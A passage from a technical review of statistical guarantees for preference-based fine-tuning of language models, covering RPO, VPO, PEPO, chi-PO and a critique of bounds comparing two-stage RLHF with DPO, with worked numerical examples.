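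$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\beta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim b}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline distribution over responses and $\alpha$ is a weight. In the experiments, $b$ is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset. The extra term is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the method is also known as DPO+SFT.

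When several policies minimise the DPO loss, the added imitation term determines which one is optimal. Suppose response 1 beat response 2 in the only comparison, and nobody compared response 3. Any split of probability between responses 1 and 3 then minimises the DPO loss, but with the imitation term, the optimal policy puts all the probability on response 1.

The connection with pessimism is less obvious. Liu and colleagues start from a game in which an adversary picks the reward:

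$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{y\sim b}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}.$$

Like SPAC's critic, the adversary chooses a reward $r$ that makes the policy look bad, but the negative log-likelihood $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)$ penalizes rewards that contradict the labels.

Now let the adversary move first. For a fixed reward the best policy is $\pi_r$, and its penalised value is the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ cancels $\log Z$ and leaves

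$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim b}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}.$$

Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, this is the RPO loss. A policy that gives the baseline's responses high probability corresponds to a reward under which no policy can do much better than the baseline.

For the game in its original order, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in the class, that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that the coefficient $C_r(\pi)$ from the FREEHAND analysis is finite. They set

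$$\alpha=\frac{1}{(1+e^R)^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{n}},\qquad\beta=\frac1{\sqrt n},$$

and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\big(C_r(\pi)^2+1\big)\sqrt{\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt n}.$$

Neither setting depends on the coverage coefficient $C_r(\pi)$, so a developer does not need to know it. If the developer did know it, dividing $\alpha$ by $C_r(\pi)$ would make the bound grow linearly with $C_r(\pi)$ instead of quadratically.

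The constants are also much smaller than those of χPO. For $R=1$, $C_r(\pi)^2=2$, $\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)=10$ and a KL divergence of 0.7, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 with about 660,000 comparisons, compared with 2.7 billion for χPO in the similar calculation above.

Changing the order of play leaves the game's solution the same if the reward class is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidate rewards is also a candidate, or if the class satisfies a slightly weaker condition. Linear rewards with bounded weights qualify, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not.

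The reward class in the four-response example contains only the true reward and the rival, so it is not convex. When the data contain neither B nor C, the two corresponding policies have the same DPO loss and the same imitation loss, so RPO can return the wrong one whatever the weight $\alpha$. Huang and colleagues' lower bounds therefore apply to RPO as well as DPO. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, the adversary would choose it, because it reduces what a policy can gain by favoring B or C. At $\beta=0.05$ and $n=1{,}000$, the policy for the average reward gives A 99.8% of the time.

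In practice, the imitation term seems to help a little. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge 150 pairs of answers for each. RPO beat DPO in 56% of pairs for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither result is conclusive alone, though RPO also scored higher on two public chat benchmarks. RPO kept the log-probability of preferred responses clearly higher during training, but its extra term directly rewards this, so it is not independent evidence of better answers.

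### Value-incentivized preference optimization

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached almost the same loss by a shorter route. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) adds to the usual likelihood the value that the best policy would have under the candidate reward:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\Big\{n\,\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)+\alpha\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi;r)\Big\}.$$

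Here $J_\beta(\pi;r)$ is the KL-penalised objective with reward $r$. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, the offline method favours the one that gives the lowest $J_\beta$. The online version flips the sign of the second term, so it favours rewards that give a high $J_\beta$ and then collects labels from raters to test them.

On its own this criterion makes no sense for comparison data, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the promised value without affecting the fit. Cen and colleagues therefore require rewards to average zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. With this normalisation, the best value equals $-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, and the loss becomes

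$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPO}}(\theta)=n\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the RPO loss, with $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ as the baseline and $\alpha/n$ as the weight. Up to a constant, the extra term is the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cal}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$, which becomes large when $\pi_\theta$ assigns very low probability to responses that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is likely to produce. HyPO instead adds the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and has to generate new responses to estimate it. VPO only needs samples from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, which can be responses already in the dataset.

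The VPO guarantees assume linear rewards, which avoids the convexity problem. Cen and colleagues state that the offline rate is $1/\sqrt n$, the same as in standard offline reinforcement learning. Later papers disagree about what coverage the result requires. Huang and colleagues describe it as a single-policy guarantee for the linear case, but a 2026 paper on ensembles, discussed next, classes a factor in the theorem as all-policy concentrability. I would not rely on VPO's guarantee under single-policy coverage until this is settled.

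### When the source of the responses is unknown

Like the KL penalty, the χPO penalty protects against overoptimisation only if the compared responses came from the reference policy. The responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose output probabilities outsiders cannot compute. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), which needs only the responses themselves.

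PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate policy on each. Let $z_i$ be the log-probability ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred response minus that of the other. Policy $\ell$ minimises

$$-\sum_{i\in\mathcal D^\ell}\log\sigma\big(\beta z_i+\lambda_i^\ell\big),\qquad\lambda_i^\ell>0,$$

among policies whose implicit reward gaps are at most $2R$. The shift $\lambda$ makes each policy a little less confident in the winner. If a response won $w$ of its $m$ comparisons with a given rival in that part of the data, the theory sets

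$$\lambda=\sigma^{-1}\!\Big(\frac wm\Big)-\sigma^{-1}\!\Big(\frac w{m+2}\Big),$$

so that a win rate of $w/m$ corresponds to the reward gap of a response with two extra losses. Three wins out of four then count as no advantage at all, while 300 out of 400 count almost in full.

The policies are then combined by taking the least favourable one for each response:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\tilde\pi^\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}.$$

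Here $\zeta^\ell(x)$ is the average log-ratio of policy $\ell$ on responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. Subtracting it puts the implicit rewards on a common scale, where the average response in the dataset has a reward of about zero. PEPO uses this sample average in place of the data distribution's probabilities, so it does not need the distribution itself. A response keeps a high probability only if every policy gives it a high implicit reward, which is unlikely to happen by chance for a response with few labels.

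For $S$ prompts and $A$ responses with unrelated rewards, Barla and colleagues use $L=\lceil\tfrac72\log(SA^2/\delta)\rceil$ policies and assume that repeated comparisons of the same pair are split evenly. With high probability, the regularised regret against any policy $\pi$ is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\bar C^{\pi}e^{R}SA^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\;\frac{C^{\pi}e^{R}SA^2\log(1/\delta)}{\beta n}\right\},$$

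up to logarithms and powers of $R$. Both coverage coefficients now use the unknown data distribution in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The $1/\sqrt n$ part does not depend on $\beta$, so setting $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ turns it into a bound on ordinary regret at an extra cost of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})/\sqrt n$.

The ensemble leaves each policy with little training data when comparisons are few. With one prompt, ten responses and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives 33 policies, so each would train on about 30 of 1,000 comparisons. The formula for $\lambda$ also needs repeated labels on the same pair, and it gives an infinite value for a response that won every time, as usually happens when each pair of texts has only one label. Barla and colleagues therefore treat $\lambda$ and $L$ as tuning parameters in their language-model experiments. Two or three policies worked best, and for two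 of the models a larger ensemble did worse because each policy trained on less data.

Generating text also becomes harder because no single network represents $\pi_{\text{out}}$. One can sample from it exactly by drawing a response from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability that depends on how well the others agree, but this takes many attempts when the policies disagree. The main experiments use a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token, and the theorem does not cover this approximation.

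Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2, a public chat benchmark. The token-by-token approximation beat the initial Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. For Mistral, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, respectively. Each method was scored at its best epoch, so the results don't reflect how hard it is to choose when to stop training. Still, they suggest that an ensemble is useful when the responses come from other models.

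### The tabular bounds side by side

Barla and colleagues compare their bound with those of χPO and DPO+SFT for finite lists of prompts and responses, where $\log|\Pi|$ and $\log N_{\mathcal R}$ are both about $SA\log n$. Their comparison needs corrections. For χPO, it omits $M$ and does not square $e^{2R}$ when converting regret into a number of comparisons. For DPO+SFT, it gives the fourth power of the coverage coefficient. This should be the square, as one of the paper's footnotes implies, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $C_r(\pi)\le\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}$ when the baseline and the data both follow the reference policy.

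The table uses the original theorems with $M=2R$. The columns for coverage, reward range and problem size give the factors that enter the number of comparisons needed for a given regret, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret in $n$ | Coverage | Reward range | Problem size | Coverage coefficient needed? | Data distribution needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO, tuned $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\bar C^\pi$ | $R^2e^{4R}$ | $SA$ | Yes | Yes, as the reference policy |
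| χPO, untuned $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $(\bar C^\pi)^2$ | $R^2e^{4R}$ | $SA$ | No | Yes, as the reference policy |
| DPO+SFT (RPO) | $1/\sqrt n$ | $(\bar C^\pi)^2$ | $e^{4R}$ | $SA$ | No | Only a baseline that the data cover |
| PEPO | $1/\sqrt n$, or $1/(\beta n)$ for regularised regret | $\bar C^\pi$, or $C^\pi$ at the fast rate | $e^{R}$ | $SA^2$ | No | No |

For one prompt, ten responses, $\bar C^\pi=5$, $R=1$ and a regret of 0.1, these factors give about 140,000 comparisons for PEPO, 270,000 for tuned χPO and 1.4 million for the other two. With more than about 20 responses, tuned χPO has a smaller bound than PEPO, because PEPO's bound includes the factor $A^2$. These are upper bounds from different proofs, so better analysis may remove part of the difference. In particular, the exact rate Ji and colleagues found for numerical rewards grows only linearly in $A$.

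The two χPO rows differ because the best $\beta$ depends on $\bar C^\pi$, which depends on a good policy that the developer has not yet found. Without knowing $\bar C^\pi$, one can set $\beta=16Me^{2R}\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, but the bias term $\beta\bar C^\pi$ then grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient instead of its square root. At $\bar C^\pi=100$, with the theorem's constants, this choice needs about 7 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound as the best $\beta$. The increase is smaller than the factor of 100 implied by the scaling alone because only one of the bound's three terms gets worse. Huang and colleagues prove that some $\beta$ achieves the better rate against every comparison policy at once, but they know of no way to find it from the data.

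None of these guarantees covers the most common practical case, a neural network trained on responses from unknown models. χPO allows general policy classes but requires knowing the data distribution. PEPO does not, but it assumes a finite table of unrelated rewards. According to Barla and colleagues, designing a direct method that allows general policy classes without knowing the data distribution is an open problem.

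## Two-stage RLHF and DPO compared under linear models

The guarantees in the previous sections rest on different assumptions, so they do not show directly whether two-stage RLHF or DPO makes better use of the same comparisons. Nika and colleagues analyse both methods in one setting and obtain bounds of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for two-stage RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. They interpret these bounds as favouring RLHF when comparisons are few and DPO when comparisons are plentiful. The dependence on dimension is sound, but the difference in rates in $n$ comes from a looser proof for RLHF.

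### One setting for both methods

The true reward is linear, $r^*=\omega^{*\top}\phi$, with values between 0 and 1, $d_R$ features of norm at most 1 and weights of norm at most $F$. Policies are log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)},\qquad\|\theta\|\le B,$$

with $d_P$ features $\psi$, also of norm at most 1. The reference policy belongs to this class, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Each method finds the exact optimum of its own objective, so the only errors come from limited data.

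DPO also needs the regularised optimum to be log-linear. Nika and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features, $\phi=M\psi$ for some matrix $M$. The closed form then gives

$$\theta^*=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\tfrac1\beta M^\top\omega^* .$$

The limit $B$ therefore has to grow like $1/\beta$ as the temperature $\beta$ falls, or the class no longer contains the optimum. If neither feature set has redundant features, $d_R$ cannot exceed $d_P$, so in this setting DPO has at least as many parameters to fit as the reward model.

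Let $\Sigma_R$ and $\Sigma_P$ be the covariance matrices of the feature differences between compared responses, and let $\Lambda_R=\|(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\|$ and $\Lambda_P=\|(\Sigma_P+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\|$ measure coverage. Write $D(\pi)=\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)-\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\pi)$ for the regularisation term. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound for two-stage RLHF is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=D(\hat\pi)+\Theta\left(\frac{\Lambda_R}{S_R}\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\Lambda_R F\sqrt\lambda\right),$$

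and the bound for DPO is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=D(\hat\pi)+\Theta\left(\frac{\Lambda_P^2(d_P+1)}{\beta n}+\beta\lambda\Lambda_P^2B^2\right)\quad\text{if}\quad n\ge c\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)}{\beta^2B^2}.$$

Here $\Sigma_P^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions that the data cover, and $c$ is a constant. The printed DPO theorem has $\Lambda_P$ instead of $\Lambda_P^2$ and $\beta$ instead of $\beta^2$ in the condition on $n$. The proof gives $\Lambda_P^2$, and the appendix lemma behind the theorem has $\beta^2$.

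When the data cover every direction, $\lambda$ can be close to zero. Dropping coverage, constants and $D$ then leaves $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and $d_P/(\beta n)$.

### How Nika and colleagues read the bounds

The RLHF bound grows with $\sqrt{d_R}$ and the DPO bound with $d_P$. RLHF therefore looks better when the dimensions are equal and $n$ is small, and much better when $d_R$ is much smaller than $d_P$.

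They conclude that RLHF has smaller regret than DPO when the sample size $n$ is below the dimension, and that DPO has smaller regret once $n$ is far above it.

The paper's third comparison concerns the temperature $\beta$. RLHF can set $\beta=0$, which removes $D$ from its bound and leaves the rest unchanged. DPO cannot, because its bound contains $1/\beta$. The best $\beta$ for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its bound of the same order. The regularisation term is then at most $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the best policy, so it shrinks at the same rate. With these choices, both methods have $1/\sqrt n$ bounds on ordinary regret, and DPO needs $d_P/d_R$ times as many comparisons to reach the same bound.

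Setting $\beta=0$ is safe only when the comparisons cover every feature direction. In the earlier three-response example, where raters compared response B only once, $\Lambda_R$ equals $\sqrt n$, which cancels the improvement from more data.

### Where the two formulas cross

The reduced bounds are equal when

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}=\frac{d_P}{\beta n},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n=\frac{d_P^2}{\beta^2d_R}.$$

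At $\beta=0.1$ this is 10,000 comparisons if both dimensions are 100, and 100 million if $d_R=100$ and $d_P=10{,}000$.

| $n$ | RLHF, $d_R=100$ | DPO, $d_P=100$ | DPO, $d_P=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

These figures come from formulas without constants or regularisation terms, and the omitted terms can move the crossing a long way. With equal dimensions of 100 and $\Lambda_R=\Lambda_P=10$, the crossing rises from 10,000 to a million comparisons, because the coverage factor is squared in the DPO bound. The curvature factor appears explicitly as $S_R$ in the RLHF theorem, but a similar factor is folded into the constant in the main DPO theorem. With good coverage and $F=2$, including the factor in both bounds multiplies the crossing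 by about 3,200, to 32 million comparisons.

The regularisation term can also be larger than both bounds. If the reference policy gives the best response 10% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, converting regularised regret to ordinary regret can add up to 0.23, while both bounds equal 0.1 where they cross.

### Fewer comparisons than parameters

With $d_R=d_P=4{,}096$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the reduced bounds are 2 for RLHF and 41 for DPO. Both exceed 1, the largest possible regret, so they cannot show which method is better.

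The full theorems lead to the same conclusion for any $\lambda$. If $n<d_R$, some feature direction has no data, so $\Lambda_R=1/\sqrt\lambda$ and the RLHF bound is at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}\cdot F\sqrt\lambda=F,$$

up to a constant. With features of norm at most 1, rewards can only reach 1 if $F\ge1$. The corresponding part of the DPO bound is $\beta B^2$. With shared features and a uniform reference policy, $B$ must be at least $F/\beta$ to include the optimum for every reward in the class, so this part is at least $F^2/\beta$, which is 10 or more at $\beta=0.1$.

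DPO's theorem may not apply. If the $n$ feature differences are linearly independent, $\Sigma_P$ has $n$ positive eigenvalues that sum to at most 4, so their reciprocals sum to at least $n^2/4$. The condition on $n$ then requires $n\le4\beta^2B^2$, apart from the constant. With $\beta B=2$, it fails above about 16 comparisons until the data start to cover all $d_P$ directions.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) has a different condition for its bound on log-linear DPO:

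$$n\ge\frac{8G^2}{\lambda_{\min}}\log\frac d\delta .$$

$G$ bounds the length of the feature differences, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance, and $d$ is the number of directions to learn. Since $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most $G^2/d$, even the best-designed dataset must contain at least $8d\log(d/\delta)$ comparisons. At $\delta=0.01$, that is about 7,400 comparisons for $d=100$ and about 420,000 for $d=4{,}096$. The analysis also assumes that the DPO loss is strongly convex, which is true for log-linear policies but not for neural networks in general.

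A developer with fewer comparisons than parameters therefore cannot use these theorems to choose a method. One of the methods may well do better in that setting, but showing this would require other evidence.

### With shared features, both methods return the same policy

Suppose the reward model and the policy use the same features, $\phi=\psi$. Let $u_i$ be the feature vector of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus that of the other. The normalising constants of $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel within a pair, so DPO's implicit reward gap is

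$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top u_i .$$

Now define $\omega=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO loss becomes

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(\omega^\top u_i),$$

which is the loss for fitting the reward model. Let $\hat\omega$ be its minimiser. DPO returns the policy with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}+\hat\omega/\beta$. Two-stage RLHF puts the fitted reward $\hat\omega^\top\phi$ into the closed form and gets $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat\omega^\top\phi/\beta}$, rescaled, which has the same parameters.

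For example, suppose 100 raters compare two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and 73 prefer the first. The fitted reward gap is $\log(73/27)\approx0.99$. At $\beta=0.5$, RLHF gives the first response odds of $e^{0.99/0.5}\approx7.3$, or a probability of 88%. DPO sets $\beta$ times the log-odds to 0.99, which gives the same 88%. For this one-parameter problem, the reduced bounds are 0.1 for RLHF and 0.02 for DPO. Since the policies are identical, the difference between the bounds must come from the proofs.

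The features only need to agree up to a vector that depends on the prompt, because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt are equivalent under Rafailov and colleagues' definition. Kang's observation in the opening section covers matching classes beyond linear models, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a version of it with an entropy bonus in place of the reference policy.

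The argument assumes that the norm limits do not bind. Nika and colleagues restrict $\omega$ to a ball of radius $F$ and $\theta$ to a ball of radius $B$, both centered at zero. To match the reward model's limit, DPO would need a ball of radius $F/\beta$ around $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The mismatch matters most when $n<d$ and the feature differences are linearly independent, because the loss then has no minimum without a norm limit. The two methods can also disagree in directions that no comparison covers, since each can set the parameters differently there.

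The equivalence also helps in judging Nika and colleagues' results on training speed. For gradient descent on the whole dataset, they bound the squared distance to the fitted parameters after $t$ steps by a term of order $(1-1/n)^t$ for the reward model and $\frac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$ for DPO. Taken literally, these bounds imply that with 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, shrinking the exponential factor by 1,000 takes about 69,000 steps for the reward model and 690,000 for DPO. But with shared features, a step of size $\eta$ on the reward loss changes $\omega$ exactly as a step of size $\eta/\beta^2$ on the DPO loss does. With these step sizes, two runs that start from the reference policy pass through the same policies, so DPO is not inherently slower.

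The dependence on $n$ is also doubtful. The proof includes the claim that the gradient's length stays above a positive constant everywhere, but the gradient is zero at any minimum inside the norm limit. In the usual analysis of logistic regression, the number of steps depends on the curvature factor and on how unevenly the data cover the feature directions, but not directly on $n$ or $\beta$.

For RLHF's second stage, Nika and colleagues use a modified policy gradient whose error is at most of order $e^{-t}/\beta$ after $t$ steps. This bound requires the feature vectors of all possible responses to all sampled prompts to be linearly independent. The policy therefore needs at least as many parameters as there are such prompt–response pairs, which no language model has for free text.

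### Comparing bounds of the same kind

Only the DPO proof uses the fact that the penalised objective is flat at its maximum. For DPO, Nika and colleagues write regularised regret as $\beta$ times a KL divergence between two log-linear policies, and this divergence is at most of order $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. For RLHF, they use the three-term split and get a bound proportional to $\Lambda_R\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma_R+\lambda I}$, which does not account for the near-cancellation of errors described earlier.

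The DPO argument applies to RLHF with no new assumptions. Both the learned policy and the regularised optimum have the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\omega^\top\phi/\beta}$, so, with $\lambda$ close to zero,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|^2\le\frac{\Lambda_R^2}{2\beta}\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|^2_{\Sigma_R}=O\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_R^2\,d_R}{S_R^2\,\beta n}\right).$$

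This agrees with the $1/n$ rates that Zhao and colleagues and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* prove for two-stage learning. The slower bound also applies to DPO, because a DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. Without coverage and curvature factors, the regularised regret of either method is therefore at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac dn},\;\frac{d}{\beta n}\right\},$$

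with $d=d_R$ for RLHF and $d=d_P$ for DPO.

The bounds no longer cross. With equal dimensions they agree at every $n$, and both switch to the faster rate at $n=d/\beta^2$. With $d_R=100$, $d_P=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, a million comparisons give bounds of 0.001 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. At 100 million, where the earlier table had a tie, the RLHF bound is still 100 times smaller.

Nika and colleagues claim a matching lower bound for RLHF, which would rule out a faster rate. But they adapt the bound from Zhu and colleagues, whose result concerns ordinary regret and applies to every method, including DPO. Nika and colleagues also set the reference policy equal to the best policy. In the hard problems, that policy gives a single response to each prompt, so with any positive $\beta$ the KL penalty keeps RLHF at the reference policy, and RLHF has zero regret.

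Ordinary regret behaves differently because expected reward is not flat at the regularised optimum. For example, if two responses have rewards 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta=1$, underestimating the reward gap by 0.1 lowers the probability of the better response from 73.1% to 71.1%. This reduces expected reward by 0.02 but the penalised objective by only about 0.001. At a fixed temperature, the learned policy's expected reward therefore approaches that of the regularised optimum at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ under either method. The proof of Nika and colleagues' lemma on $D$ for DPO produces a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ that the lemma's statement omits, so the statement appears to give a faster rate, with a remainder of order $d_P/n^{3/2}$.

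### Where the dimension advantage comes from

When $d_R$ is smaller than $d_P$, RLHF keeps the better bound because its reward model uses $d_R$ features the developer knows are sufficient. DPO can use the same features if the developer allows only policies with $\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+M^\top\omega/\beta$. It then has $d_R$ parameters and returns the RLHF policy. The statistical advantage therefore comes from the smaller reward class and does not depend on reinforcement learning.

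For a language model, though, the restricted policy reweights the reference model's probability of each complete response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The DPO loss can train this policy, but generating text from it is hard. A developer who wants an ordinary language model has to train one to imitate the reweighted distribution, which is what RLHF's second stage does.

That second stage fits all $d_P$ parameters, and Nika and colleagues' bound understates how many prompts this requires. They use Hoeffding's inequality to show that the learned policy's average value on the sampled prompts is close to its expected value. But the inequality applies to a policy chosen independently of those prompts, and the second stage optimises its policy on them. A correct bound generally has to account for the size of the policy class, as Huang and colleagues' two-stage bound does in the number of unlabelled prompts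 it requires. The developer may therefore need many more prompts than comparisons, but no extra labels.

Nika and colleagues expect the difference in dimension to be larger when a task involves several decisions, because a simple reward can still require a complicated policy. They extend both bounds to tasks in which each action has a deterministic effect, and model how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Solving the regularised optimum for the reward at each step gives $\beta$ times a log-ratio of these frequencies, plus the value of the current state, minus the discounted value of the next state, up to a constant. When these rewards are summed along a trajectory with discounting, all the state values cancel except the first. Two trajectories that start in the same state share that value, so it cancels when they are compared, which leaves a usable DPO loss.

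The resulting bounds have the same form as before, with the dimension of the frequency model in place of $d_P$. The loss also needs the reference policy's visiting frequencies, which are hard to compute, so Nika and colleagues suggest treating the term that contains them as a tuning parameter. The RLHF bound again lacks the faster rate, so only the difference in dimensions gives a reason to prefer one method. How much this difference matters depends on whether the reward is simpler than the policy, as in the sparse-reward problem that Shi and colleagues construct, where only a few of the reward's features count.

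## When the reward is simpler than the policy

When the reward model and the policy share features for whole responses, two-stage RLHF and DPO return the same policy. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its policy also has to represent how promising each partial response is. Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more comparisons than two-stage RLHF, even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters. Their proof covers a single two-token task and a reward learner that exploits sparsity, and the lower bound for DPO applies only to very large datasets.

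### What a token-by-token policy has to represent

Write a response as tokens $a_1,\dots,a_H$, and let $s_h$ be the prompt together with the tokens before $a_h$. The regularised optimum then has next-token probabilities

$$\pi^*_\beta(a_h\mid s_h)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(s_h,a_h)-v^*(s_h)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $q^*$ and $v^*$ come from a recursion that starts at the last token and works backwards:

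$$q^*(s_h,a_h)=\begin{cases}r^*(x,y)&\text{if }a_h\text{ ends the response,}\\ v^*(s_{h+1})&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad v^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The soft value function $v^*(s)$ summarises the rewards that the reference policy might still reach from $s$. It is close to their average when $\beta$ is large and to their maximum when $\beta$ is small. Before the first token is generated, it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$.

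When we sum $\beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tokens of a response, all the intermediate values cancel, so the implicit reward of the whole response is still $r^*(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$. The individual next-token probabilities are more complicated.

Suppose a response earns reward 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $\beta=0.5$. The reference policy opens equally often with "Let", which starts a worked solution, and with "The", which states an answer immediately. It reaches the right answer 50% of the time after "Let" and 1% of the time after "The". The recursion multiplies the probabilities of "Let" and "The" by factors proportional to $1+0.5(e^2-1)\approx4.2$ and $1+0.01(e^2-1)\approx1.06$, so the optimal policy opens with "Let" 80% of the time. The reward does not depend on the first token, and changing the reference policy would change the 80% but not the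 reward.

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) introduced this view of DPO by showing that a language model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, are always the optimal $q^*$ for some reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that $q^*$ is much easier to get from a policy than from $r^*$. Taking logarithms of a policy gives $q^*$ up to a term that depends only on $s$. Getting $q^*$ from $r^*$ means summing over all possible continuations, which reinforcement learning does approximately. DPO has to learn $q^*$ from the comparisons, while a reward model only has to learn $r^*$.

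### The two-token task

Shi and colleagues build a task in which $r^*$ has few non-zero weights and $q^*$ has many. A response consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with reward

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\big[\omega^\top\psi(a)+\psi(a,b)_1\big].$$

The weight vector $\omega$ has $d$ entries, of which only $k$ are non-zero, and $\psi(a,b)_1$ is the first coordinate of the second token's features. Those features are

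$$\psi(a,b)=\psi(b)+\big(\nu^\top\psi(a)\big)e_1,\qquad e_1=(1,0,\dots,0),$$

where the vector $\nu$ may have all $d$ entries non-zero. The reference policy chooses the second token independently of the first. The soft value after the first token is therefore $\beta\,\nu^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant, and

$$q^*(a)=\beta(\omega+\nu)^\top\psi(a)+\text{constant}.$$

For example, if $\omega=(1,0,0,0)$ and $\nu=(0.3,-0.5,0.2,0.4)$, the reward model needs one non-zero weight for the first token, while the policy needs $(1.3,-0.5,0.2,0.4)$.

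In the dataset, every response repeats its first token, so raters compare $aa$ with $a'a'$. Both methods start with the correct weights for the second token and have to learn a vector $\theta$ for the first. The reward model scores $aa$ as $\beta(\theta+\nu+e_1)^\top\psi(a)$, because its features already contain $\nu$. In DPO, the term $\nu^\top\psi(a)$ cancels from the next-token probabilities because it is the same for every possible second token. The implicit reward is then $\beta(\theta+e_1)^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant, so $\theta$ has to include $\nu$.

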